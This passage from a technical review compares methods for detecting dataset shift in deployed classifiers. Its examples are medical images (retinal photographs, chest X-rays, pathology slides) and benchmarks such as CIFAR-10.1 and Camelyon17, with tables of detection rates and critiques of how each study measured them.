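| Patients with co-morbidities, such as cataract or glaucoma | 10% | 0.90 |
| Women | 60% | 0.40 |
| Latin American patients | 70% | 0.30 |
| White, African or Asian patients (three separate shifts) | 11%, 8%, 5% | 0.89–0.95 |

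The last column follows from the fact that the source already contains the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share s of the source, then in any representation

gap between source and target = (1 − s) × gap between the subgroup and everyone else

Koch and colleagues compared three tests. The first is a witness test like those of Kübler and colleagues, with a ResNet-50 as the domain classifier. The second is MMD-D, which uses a learned kernel and for which they had to shrink the images from 512 × 512 to 96 × 96 pixels to save memory. The third is BBSDs, with KS tests on the five outputs of the grading model.

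These are the detection rates of the domain classifier and MMD-D after training on 1,000 images from each distribution, where n counts only the images tested:

| Shift | Test | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbidities | Domain classifier | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Co-morbidities | MMD-D | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | Domain classifier | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
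| Ethnicity | MMD-D | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Quality | Domain classifier | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Quality | MMD-D | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Sex | Domain classifier | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Sex | MMD-D | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

All three tests kept false-positive rates close to 5%, so the differences in their detection rates are not due to some tests rejecting too readily. MMD-D's detection rate of 1.00 for ethnicity at n = 500 is doubtful, because Koch and colleagues also write that MMD-D could not detect the shift to Latin American patients.

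All methods detected a shift towards a small ethnic group more easily than one towards the Latin American majority. Koch and colleagues suggest that images from a rare group resemble images from outside the source distribution. The formula above offers a simpler explanation, because even if each group differed equally from all other patients, the gap would be about three times as large for a target of Asian patients (0.95) as for one of Latin American patients (0.30). The required sample size scales with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting the Latin American shift would take about ten times as many images.

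#### The cost of training a detector

A shift in patients' sex is the hardest to detect, and human experts cannot tell sex from a retinal photograph. With 30,000 training images from each distribution, the domain classifier detected the shift in 79% of runs at n = 500. An earlier version of the study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023), used the full training set of about 78,000 images and detected the shift in 78% of runs at n = 100 and 100% at n = 500. The rate at n = 100 fell to 8% at a resolution of 96 × 96 pixels, so the signs of sex must lie in fine detail. MMD-D received only images of this size, which puts it at a disadvantage on this shift.

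A clinic would have to collect those 30,000 target images before running the test. By then it would have been operating under the shift for a long time, and its records would probably have shown the change in the share of women much earlier.

With 100 test images, both the domain classifier and BBSDs detected the co-morbidity shift in every run, but the domain classifier had also used 500 target images for training. BBSDs therefore needed about a sixth as many target images in total. When the target consisted of photographs too poor to interpret, which the source did not contain, 50 test images were enough for both methods, though the domain classifier also used 100 training images.

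On image quality, the domain classifier's advantage justifies the extra images. It detected the shift in every run with 500 target images for training and 500 for testing. Koch and colleagues rank the domain classifier first overall, whereas the one in the 2019 study detected only 51% of shifts with the same number of target images. The two rates are not directly comparable because the shifts differ, but the classifier's better performance in Koch and colleagues' study fits the gains that Kübler and colleagues found with better-trained models and continuous scores.

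Detection still depends on how well the network suits the images. On the quality shift at n = 100, a ResNet-18 reached 0.74 instead of 0.81, and a shallow network with four convolutional layers reached 0.06, no better than chance.

### Why the outputs can stay the same

Retinopathy outputs respond to a subgroup shift only if the subgroup would receive different grades. The published accuracy figures show how much this varies. For the yes-or-no question of referral, accuracy is an average of sensitivity (the share of true cases found) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), weighted by the prevalence of disease:

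prevalence = (specificity − accuracy)/(specificity − sensitivity)

This gives (0.96 − 0.90)/(0.96 − 0.82), or about 43%, for patients with co-morbidities and about 10% for patients without them. The co-morbidity shift is thus largely a change in class proportions, the kind of shift that BBSDs detects best. The model would recommend referral for about 38% of the target images and 11% of the source images. This gap of 0.27 is larger than the KS threshold of 0.23 for five outputs and 100 images on each side.

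The same formula gives prevalences of about 13% for women and 16% for men, though these figures are rough because of rounding. Replacing a source that is 60% female with an all-female target changes the share of recommended referrals by only about one percentage point. At n = 500, the KS threshold is 0.10. The change in the output distribution is only 0.4 times the difference between the sexes, so the share of outputs below some cut-off would have to differ by 0.26 between women and men before the test could be expected to reject.

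The difference between the sexes doesn't disappear inside the network, and the last layer of a classifier shows how its outputs can ignore it. That layer computes its outputs z from an embedding h as

z = W·h + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. Any change δ in the embedding with W·δ = 0 leaves every output as it was. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied two chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 numbers in the embedding and looked at five of the outputs. Changes that have no effect on those five fill 1,019 of the 1,024 dimensions.

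Badea and colleagues then moved the embeddings of all target images in such a direction, chosen so that none of the classifier's 18 outputs changed. They tested three strengths in each of the two classifiers. MMD on 64 principal components of the embedding detected the shift in all six cases, while MMD on the five outputs never did. No test on the outputs could detect a subgroup that differs from other patients only in such directions, however many images the test received.

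The changes in these experiments are artificial, but ordinary image changes also lie mostly in directions that don't affect the outputs. When Badea and colleagues altered brightness, blur, rotation and other properties of the X-rays, typically about 87% of the squared change in the embedding had no effect on the five outputs. For a change in a random direction, the figure would have been 99.5%, so ordinary image changes affect the outputs more than random ones would.

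### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

The outputs performed better in a study of Canadian chest X-rays. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients of a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The monitored network predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

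Kore and colleagues ran MMD on three representations. The first is 512 numbers from an autoencoder trained on several public X-ray collections, and the second is the classifier's 14 outputs. For the third, they normalised these two sets of numbers separately and joined them.

#### Simulated changes in the mix of patients

The simulated shifts are milder than those in the retinal study. Kore and colleagues drew 5% to 50% of the target sample from patients in one category of age, sex, hospital site, intensive care status or patient class (inpatient or outpatient), and drew the rest in the same way as the source. The source and target samples each contained 4,000 images.

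The combined representation was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, and the outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination. This agrees with the 2019 ranking for KS tests but reverses the ranking for MMD, the test that Kore and colleagues used. The X-ray network has 14 outputs that describe much of what a radiologist would look for. Older patients and inpatients tend to have more of these findings, so a change in the mix of patients can change the outputs. A retinopathy grade depends on a narrower set of signs.

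*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) tried random projections, PCA and a network's outputs on shifts made with artificial noise and swapped features. It also chose MMD on the network's outputs, which it then used to monitor real hospital records.

Kore and colleagues could not explain why some groups were much easier to detect than others. The combined test detected the addition of 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% more for patients over 65. Part of the reason is that some added patients replace patients of the same group. Young adults make up 6% of the source, so adding 5% raises their share by 4.7 percentage points. Patients over 65 already make up 62%, so adding 30% raises their share by only 11.4 points. The actual changes therefore differ by a factor of about 2.4, rather than sixfold. This doesn't explain every case, because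 inpatients (57% of patients) were easier to detect than outpatients (19%).

#### How many X-rays the test needs

Sample size had a large effect on detection. When Kore and colleagues added male patients, the combined test's p-value fell below 0.05 at a 40% addition with 4,000 images, but never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. If about half the patients were male to begin with, the 40% addition raised their share to about 70%. A large radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one could need months.

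These p-values probably make the test look weaker than it was. Kore and colleagues ran each setting ten times and, at least for their main results, plotted the average p-value instead of the share of runs in which the test detected a shift. For a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a detection rate of about 75%, and an average of 0.10 to about 57%. The test with 500 images may therefore have detected the largest changes about half the time.

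The study does not report false-positive rates, and its smallest simulated change is 5%, so the results do not show how often each representation would signal a shift when there was none.

#### The arrival of COVID-19

COVID-19 reached the hospitals in March 2020 and brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung changes, while public health measures kept many other patients away. To track the shift, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, leaving 30 days in between. When there were too few X-rays, they lengthened the periods.

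The combined test detected both the start and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. Some delay is unavoidable because the target sample covers a whole month, and at first only a few of its images come from the new period. The test could detect the end of the wave because the source sample also moved forward, so the test compared X-rays taken after the wave with X-rays taken during it. With a fixed source from before the pandemic, the test would instead have shown a return towards normal.

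The classifier's average AUROC, which measures how well it ranks images with a finding above images without it, stayed about the same throughout. This doesn't show that COVID-19 was harmless to the system, because the classifier had no output for the new disease, and an average over the 14 old findings can't measure how well it handled COVID-19 patients. The labels used to score the classifier also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and such software can become less accurate when the patients change.

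In the simulated shifts, averages also hid changes in the scores for individual findings. When Kore and colleagues added patients from one hospital site, the averages over all findings changed by less than 3%, but some individual scores changed more.

Kore and colleagues add that an alarm can help even when staff check the model against correct labels. Suppose staff label 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the patient mix, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises from about 9% to about 19%, but the monthly check still shows about 9%. A drift alarm would show that the sample no longer represents the patients.

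### Image encoders against classifier outputs

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared features from at least five image encoders with a classifier's outputs on two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one of retinal photographs. They reduced each encoder's features to 32 principal components and ran MMD on them. They used BBSDs with KS tests for the outputs.

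The encoders were a network with random weights, the monitored classifier, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and two self-supervised networks. The two self-supervised networks learned without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. One learned from ImageNet and the other from the same type of medical image as the test data. On retinal photographs, Roschewitz and colleagues also tried RetFound, a large self-supervised model trained on retinal photographs.

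They tested three kinds of shift by resampling the images: changes in prevalence, in the proportion of women, and in the proportion of images from each scanner or site. Each detection rate comes from 200 resamples:

| Shift | Target sample | Outputs with KS | Features with MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, average over datasets | 1,000 images | best | under 50% |
| Sex, chest X-rays | 250 images | under 5% | 85% on average (self-supervised) |
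| Sex, chest X-rays | 1,000 images | under 5% | 100% (self-supervised) |
| Scanner, mammograms | 250 exams | 25% | at least 80% (all but random weights) |

The result for prevalence agrees with the small-image benchmark, where BBSDs also did best on knock-outs. The results for sex and scanners reverse the 2019 ranking. A detection rate under 5% is no better than chance. In one setting, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%. With 1,000 target images, 2,000 source images and two outputs, the KS threshold is about 0.057. That 19-point change produces a gap that large only if the shares of men and women with outputs below some cut-off differ by at least 30 percentage points, which is unlikely for a pneumonia classifier.

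Training an encoder on labels did not help detect subtle shifts. Even in large samples, features from the pneumonia classifier and from the network trained to classify ImageNet photographs did not reveal the fall from 44% to 25% women. Training on labels encourages a network to discard information that doesn't help with its task. Self-supervised training doesn't encourage a network to discard signs of sex in this way. The self-supervised network trained only on ordinary photographs sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images, so a hospital could use a publicly available encoder instead of training its own.

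Random weights performed worst on mammograms, although an untrained autoencoder was the best representation to use with MMD in the 2019 study. Random filters respond to heavy noise, but the difference between two mammography scanners may be visible only in particular textures.

Koch and colleagues needed 30,000 target retinal images to train a detector for a change from 60% to 100% women, while Roschewitz and colleagues detected smaller changes in chest X-rays with 250 images and no training on the target. However, a patient's sex is often visible on a chest X-ray but not on a retinal photograph, and Roschewitz and colleagues used a self-supervised encoder, which Koch and colleagues did not try. It is therefore unclear how much such an encoder would reduce the number of retinal images needed.

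#### Combining the two tests

Roschewitz and colleagues also combined the two tests into one detector. It reports a shift if any p-value from the outputs or self-supervised features falls below α/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 target images, it detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time on all four datasets. On tabular data, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt had also found that the best detector combined outputs with input features.

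The stricter threshold makes shifts only slightly harder to detect. With two classes, the significance level for each output falls from 0.025 to 0.017, which raises the gap needed for a KS test to detect a shift by less than 5%.

False-positive rates were close to 5% except on mammograms, where the output test and the combination raised somewhat more false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to chance differences between small samples of unbalanced classes, but a valid p-value already allows for chance. A better explanation may be that each mammography exam contains four images of the same woman, which produce similar outputs, while a standard KS test treats them as independent. For MMD, Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling whole exams.

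#### Identifying the kind of shift

Because outputs and features respond to different shifts, a user can compare them to find out what has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues proceed as follows once the combined test has raised an alarm:

1. Estimate the target's class proportions from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the source images to match those proportions, and compare the features again. If they no longer differ, the shift was in prevalence alone.
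3. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

With 500 target images, this procedure identified 85% of prevalence shifts. It also identified 89% of scanner and site shifts, a figure that includes mammogram results from 250 exams. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of cases in which both prevalence and the scanner or site had changed.

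Step 1 is reliable only if the classifier's outputs for each class stay the same. Suppose a new scanner makes every lung look slightly cloudier and the classifier predicts more pneumonia. The procedure would estimate a higher prevalence and resample the source to match. The outputs would then agree, so it would report a change in prevalence that never happened. The good results for scanner shifts suggest that this was uncommon on these datasets, where the outputs often barely changed with the scanner.

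### Alarms and the model's accuracy

A more sensitive representation also raises more alarms about harmless changes. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, give an example with microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. The model, PathGen-CLIP, matches each image to a written description of tumour or normal tissue. The source data came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the other two hospitals each used a different scanner.

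Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two new hospitals and compared their embeddings with those from the source hospitals. MMD was about 25 times as large as for batches from the source hospitals, and a simple domain classifier could easily tell the new images from the source images. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a batch lies from the source relative to the source's spread, was about twice as large at the hospital where AUROC rose. The size of the shift therefore didn't predict the change in performance, although two hospitals are too few to estimate how often this happens.

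The model's confidence was more informative. Its predicted tumour probabilities moved towards 0.5 at the hospital where performance fell, while the probabilities for tumour and normal images stayed further apart at the other hospital.

Badea and colleagues tested the same idea with ten types of image change, such as blur and low contrast, each at three strengths. Each test compared 200 source images with 200 altered target images. Across the two classifiers, MMD on the embedding's principal components raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and MMD on the five outputs did so in 52%. Each test raised one or two false alarms in the 30 comparisons without a shift that were run for each classifier. The test and the images were the same for both representations, so the difference in detection must come from the representation. This was not certain in the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues.

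Testing the outputs can also detect changes that testing the embedding misses. In an experiment with two other networks, Badea and colleagues changed the embeddings just enough to raise all five outputs by a constant. MMD on the outputs detected the two larger increases in both networks, while MMD on the embedding detected none, probably because the necessary change was small compared with the ordinary variation between X-rays. The larger increases also made the predicted probabilities less accurate, so a monitor that tested only the embedding would have missed a harmful change.

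Badea and colleagues also tested which signals predict how much an image change harms a classifier, measured by the rise in its Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities). They tested each prediction on a type of image change and a classifier that they had not used to fit it. The change in the average output probabilities predicted the rise with a typical error of 0.007, about half the error from always guessing the average rise (0.015). MMD on the embedding's principal components did no better than always guessing the average.

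The ranking reversed when Badea and colleagues measured the damage by the fall in AUROC. MMD on the principal components then had the smallest error, and the change in average probabilities did worse than guessing the average. If every probability rises but the images stay in the same order, the Brier score can get worse while AUROC does not change. Both original classifiers had an AUROC below 0.75, the minimum set in advance, so the exact errors may not apply to a model good enough for hospital use.

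## Small samples and natural shifts

When experimenters inject a shift, they choose the kind of difference the tests have to find, so a ranking based on injected shifts may not hold for natural ones, such as those caused by a new hospital or a new way of collecting photographs. Much of the evidence on natural shifts comes from samples of only 10 to 50 examples, and most two-sample tests detect little at that size.

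### The natural datasets of 2019

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on data they had not altered. In one case, the source is MNIST and the target is USPS, a set of handwritten digits from the US postal service, with 1,000 images in each part. They published those results only as graphs and did not discuss them.

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The source images show the objects from 0 to 175 degrees and the target images from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected this shift and correctly found none when images from all angles were mixed at random. But the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles, perhaps because many of the objects look much the same from behind.

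The published sample sizes do not quite fit this split. Photographing 100 objects every 5 degrees over half a turn gives 3,600 source images, but the study lists 2,400 for training and another 2,400 for validation, a total of 4,800. Some validation images must have come from the target angles or the training set, and either would change how hard the shift was to detect.

The tests also found a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which most researchers treat as random samples from one source. The domain classifier's most anomalous images included many sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues chose the sixes after looking at the images, but the result would still be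 significant after correcting for all ten digits, which would lower the threshold to about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

The difference is small despite the tiny p-value. MNIST has about 5,900 training sixes and 960 test sixes, and at those sample sizes the p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 in a single pixel. Rabanser and colleagues also found this shift harmless when they checked it with labelled examples.

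### How Detectron works

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test for shifts that may harm the deployed model. The paper starts from the observation that a model often works well beyond its training data. A small network trained on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees had nearly the same accuracy at every angle tested between −5 and 85 degrees. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives another example of a harmless shift. A simple network still had close to 100% accuracy on MNIST images with the corners blacked out, probably because the digits are in the centre.

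Detectron looks for inputs on which the training data do not settle the answer. If two classifiers do equally well on source data but give different labels to a target example, at least one of them is wrong about it, and the source data cannot show which. The test works as follows:

1. Take the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and n unlabelled target examples.
2. Train a new classifier g of the same type to predict the correct labels on the training data and any label other than f's on the target examples.
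3. Stop early if g's performance on held-out source data drops by more than 5%.
4. Remove the target examples on which g disagrees with f, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no examples left.
5. Calculate the disagreement rate, the share of the n target examples on which at least one new classifier disagreed with f.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on 100 random samples of n unseen source examples. Report a shift if the target's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of these 100 rates.

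With N classes, the loss for disagreeing on a target example x is

−(1/(N − 1)) × sum over classes c other than f(x) of log g_c(x)

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. The loss is smallest when g gives no probability to f's label and spreads it evenly over the others. Each target example has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more training example right.

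If the target resembles the source, a rule that changes the labels of target examples will usually also change those of similar training examples, which raises the loss. The new classifier can then disagree only by memorising individual examples, and early stopping limits this. If the target is different, the classifier can change its answers there without increasing the loss much. Training for too long makes the disagreement rate approach 100% on both source and target, so the test can no longer distinguish them.

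Detectron measures disagreement on the same target examples it trained on, whereas a domain classifier holds some out. This inflates the disagreement rate, but it inflates the 100 source rates in the same way.

A second version averages the class probabilities of f and the new classifiers for each example and calculates the entropy of that average. It then uses a KS test to compare the entropies of target and source examples.

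Detectron needs the original training data and a lot of computation. Step 6 can require training 500 classifiers, but a user can do this before deployment. Each later check at the same sample size requires training at most five more.

### Detection rates with 10 to 50 examples

Ginsberg and colleagues used three natural shifts, all of which harm the deployed model:

| Dataset | Source | Target | Performance on source | Performance on target |
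|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 new images, collected in nearly the same way | 87% accuracy | 77% accuracy |
| Camelyon17 (lymph node tissue) | Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 | Hospital 5 | 93% accuracy | 81% accuracy |
| Heart disease (nine features) | Cleveland and Hungary | Switzerland and Long Beach | AUROC 0.88 (trees), 0.85 (neural network) | AUROC 0.70 (trees), 0.42 (neural network) |

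The comparison also included three methods besides BBSDs, the domain classifier and MMD-D. The relative Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an embedding is for its class compared with how unusual it is for the data as a whole. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the test compares either their disagreement or their entropy. H-divergence compares the losses of generative models trained on the source, the target and a mixture of both.

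These are the detection rates at α = 0.05, each from 100 target samples, with a standard error of up to 0.05:

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | Camelyon17, n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | Heart disease, n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSDs | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
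| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Domain classifier | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| MMD-D | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| H-divergence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
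| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Detectron came first on all three datasets, but the second-best method varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10.1 it was the deep ensemble, using entropy at n = 10 and n = 20 and disagreement at n = 50. On Camelyon17 it was MMD-D at n = 10 and n = 20 and the relative Mahalanobis distance at n = 50, which was only 0.02 ahead of BBSDs. On heart disease it was the domain classifier, which tied with H-divergence at n = 10.

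The 2019 ranking therefore only partly carries over. Averaged over the three datasets, BBSDs detect 48% of these shifts at n = 50, almost exactly their average on the injected shifts. But the domain classifier averages 54%, compared with 11% in 2019. On images, Ginsberg and colleagues initialised it with the deployed classifier's weights, so it did not have to learn to recognise images from a few examples. On heart disease, they used boosted decision trees for the domain classifier and a neural network for BBSDs, which may explain part of the large difference there.

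The low detection rate for BBSDs on CIFAR-10.1 is unsurprising. If accuracy fell ten points because a tenth of the images were harder, KS tests on the ten outputs would need about 300 images to detect the shift, as they did for injected shifts that altered a tenth of the target data.

MMD-D's detection rate of 0.24 on CIFAR-10.1 at n = 10 is doubtful because it falls to 0.05 at n = 50. A valid test should detect a shift more often as the sample grows, so MMD-D may have rejected the null hypothesis too often at the smallest sample size.

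### Disagreement and actual errors

Detectron detected these shifts more often than a test that counts the model's errors on labelled images would have. On Camelyon17, the error rate rises from 7% to 19%. With ten labelled target images, an exact binomial test at α = 0.05 would need three errors to reject, which would happen in 29% of samples. Detectron rejected in 97% of samples without labels. On CIFAR-10.1 with 50 images, the labelled test would need 12 errors and would reject about half the time, compared with 83% and 92% for the two versions of Detectron.

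Detectron must therefore use information other than the errors. Some of it may concern risk, since the model can be right by luck about an image it might easily have misclassified. Some may be unrelated to errors, such as the higher contrast of hospital 5's slides. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they do not include a harmless shift. The 5% false-positive rate applies only when there is no shift.

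Some evidence links disagreement between classifiers to errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers and removed the images on which the classifiers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining images rose. The images removed early were therefore mostly ones that the deployed model would have misclassified.

Their formal definition, however, counts a shift as harmful if two or more models that do well on the source disagree more often on the target, without reference to the deployed model's errors. The result depends on which models one allows. In a toy example with a curved boundary between two classes, Ginsberg shows that straight-line classifiers cannot disagree on either a near or a distant group of new points. Quadratic classifiers can disagree only on the distant group, and more flexible ones can disagree on both. Allowing very flexible models could therefore raise alarms about harmless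 shifts, and allowing only overly simple ones could miss harmful shifts.

### Monitoring without retraining

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed the need to train classifiers during deployment. Their method, D3M, gives the deployed network a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over each class score instead of a single value. It works in three steps:

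1. For a batch of source examples, draw scores from these distributions and then draw a label for each example. Record the share of labels that differ from the model's usual predictions. Do this 5,000 times and keep the largest share.
2. Repeat step 1 for 1,000 source batches to obtain a reference distribution.
3. Calculate the same maximum for each target batch, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the reference distribution.

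The draws for different examples are independent, so the result depends on each example's chance of receiving an unusual label. At the standard setting, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.1 and heart disease, that chance is one minus the model's top probability. D3M then in effect tests whether the model's confidence has fallen, much as the coverage detector does on ImageNet. It would miss a shift that causes errors without lowering the model's confidence.

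D3M had these detection rates at α = 0.10:

| Dataset | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues conclude that D3M is competitive with the best earlier methods, but their comparison favours it. They report D3M's detection rates at α = 0.10, while their rates for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published at α = 0.05. For a normally distributed statistic, a detection rate of 0.74 at α = 0.10 corresponds to about 0.61 at α = 0.05. They also chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rates and averaged only runs whose false-positive rate was below 10%. The comparison leaves out Detectron's entropy version, which did better than D3M in eight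 of the nine cases up to n = 50. D3M's results on heart disease also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at n = 50.

The more informative experiment uses the records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model on earlier patients to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods up to the end of 2021. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the target patients with people over 85, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift. This shift was easy to detect, since 7.8% of the older group died, compared with 0.8% of the younger one.

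The theory behind D3M supports weaker conclusions about harm than it appears to. It limits false alarms when alternative models disagree no more on the target than on the source, which is different from the deployed model making no more errors. A lemma links the two if the rise in disagreement is at least twice the bound on the total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability between source and target), plus a margin. No shift can meet this condition, because an inequality in the lemma's own proof implies that the rise in disagreement can never exceed the distance itself.

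Another variant, Meta-detectron from *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), still uses retraining but not ensembles. It uses a KS test to compare the entropies from two classifiers, one trained to disagree on the target and the other trained to disagree on unshifted images.

### Detecting any change and detecting harm

On COIL-100, an alarm on the new angles is correct if the goal is to detect changed inputs but false if the goal is to detect a failing classifier, so a single detection rate cannot measure success at both. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for the two goals and notes that measuring a fall in performance requires labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's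 expected loss above its level on source data.

With about 1,000 medical images, the best-supported way to detect any change is to combine KS tests on the outputs with MMD on self-supervised features, as Roschewitz and colleagues did. With 10 to 50 examples, Detectron's entropy version has the best results on natural shifts, but the user needs the training data and enough compute to run it.

The outputs are a better guide to harm than the embedding when there are no labels, though the evidence is thin. In Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues' tabular benchmark, BBSDs raised fewer alarms than MMD when accuracy fell only slightly. In Badea and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the outputs predicted harm better by one measure and the embedding by another. D3M's low alarm rate on the hospital records is promising but comes from a single dataset. Methods that estimate the model's error from unlabelled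 data may need larger samples. When Ginsberg and colleagues tested one such method, Projection Norm, on CIFAR-10.1, it detected the shift in 39% of runs with 50 images and needed about 500 to detect it almost always.

A small random sample of labels may be enough to test directly whether a shift has lowered accuracy. By the usual normal approximation, a test on the error rate would detect the fall in accuracy 90% of the time with about 60 labelled images on Camelyon17 and about 120 on CIFAR-10.1. The sample must be random to measure overall accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues instead labelled the images that the domain classifier scored as most anomalous, which can exaggerate the damage. If a shift ruins a tenth of the images, the model may be wrong about nearly all of the most anomalous ones, even though its overall accuracy has fallen by at most ten points.

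## Why the studies rank the methods differently

BBSDs with KS tests ranked first on MNIST and CIFAR-10, KS tests on raw features ranked first on 21 tabular datasets, and MMD on self-supervised features did better than the classifier's outputs at detecting changes of scanner and sex in medical images. These results can all be right because the studies differ in much more than their methods. The table below compares the main studies. The last two, by Hinder and colleagues and by Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, 2023), used artificial data so that they could vary one property of a shift at a time.

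| Study | Data | Representations and tests | Shifts | n | Runs per setting | Measure | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Pixels, PCA, projection, autoencoders, outputs; KS, MMD, chi-squared, domain classifier | Noise, image changes, adversarial, knock-out | 10–10,000 | 5 | Detection rate | Not in the published tables |
| Kübler and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Pixels, outputs; learned witness, two MMD variants | Same as above | 10–10,000 | 5 | Detection rate | On two other datasets |
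| Pullu and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Pixels, projection; KS, MMD | Same as above | 10–10,000 | 5 | Detection rate | From 60 comparisons |
| Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt | 21 tables | Features, PCA, projection, outputs; KS, chi-squared, domain classifier | Noise, adversarial, class proportions, selection bias | 10–2,000 | 5 | Rank, detection rate | One case in eleven of the accuracy score |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | ImageNet | Outputs, embeddings; KS, MMD, coverage | Noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial, new images | 10–1,000 | 15 | AUROC | Only through AUROC |
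| Sodar and Sekseria | News articles | Three text embeddings; KS, MMD | Share of sports articles | 5,000 | 5 | Mean p-value | Mean p-value without a shift |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs | Outputs with KS, encoder features with MMD | Prevalence, sex, scanner | 250–1,000 | 200 | Detection rate | Near 5% except on mammograms |
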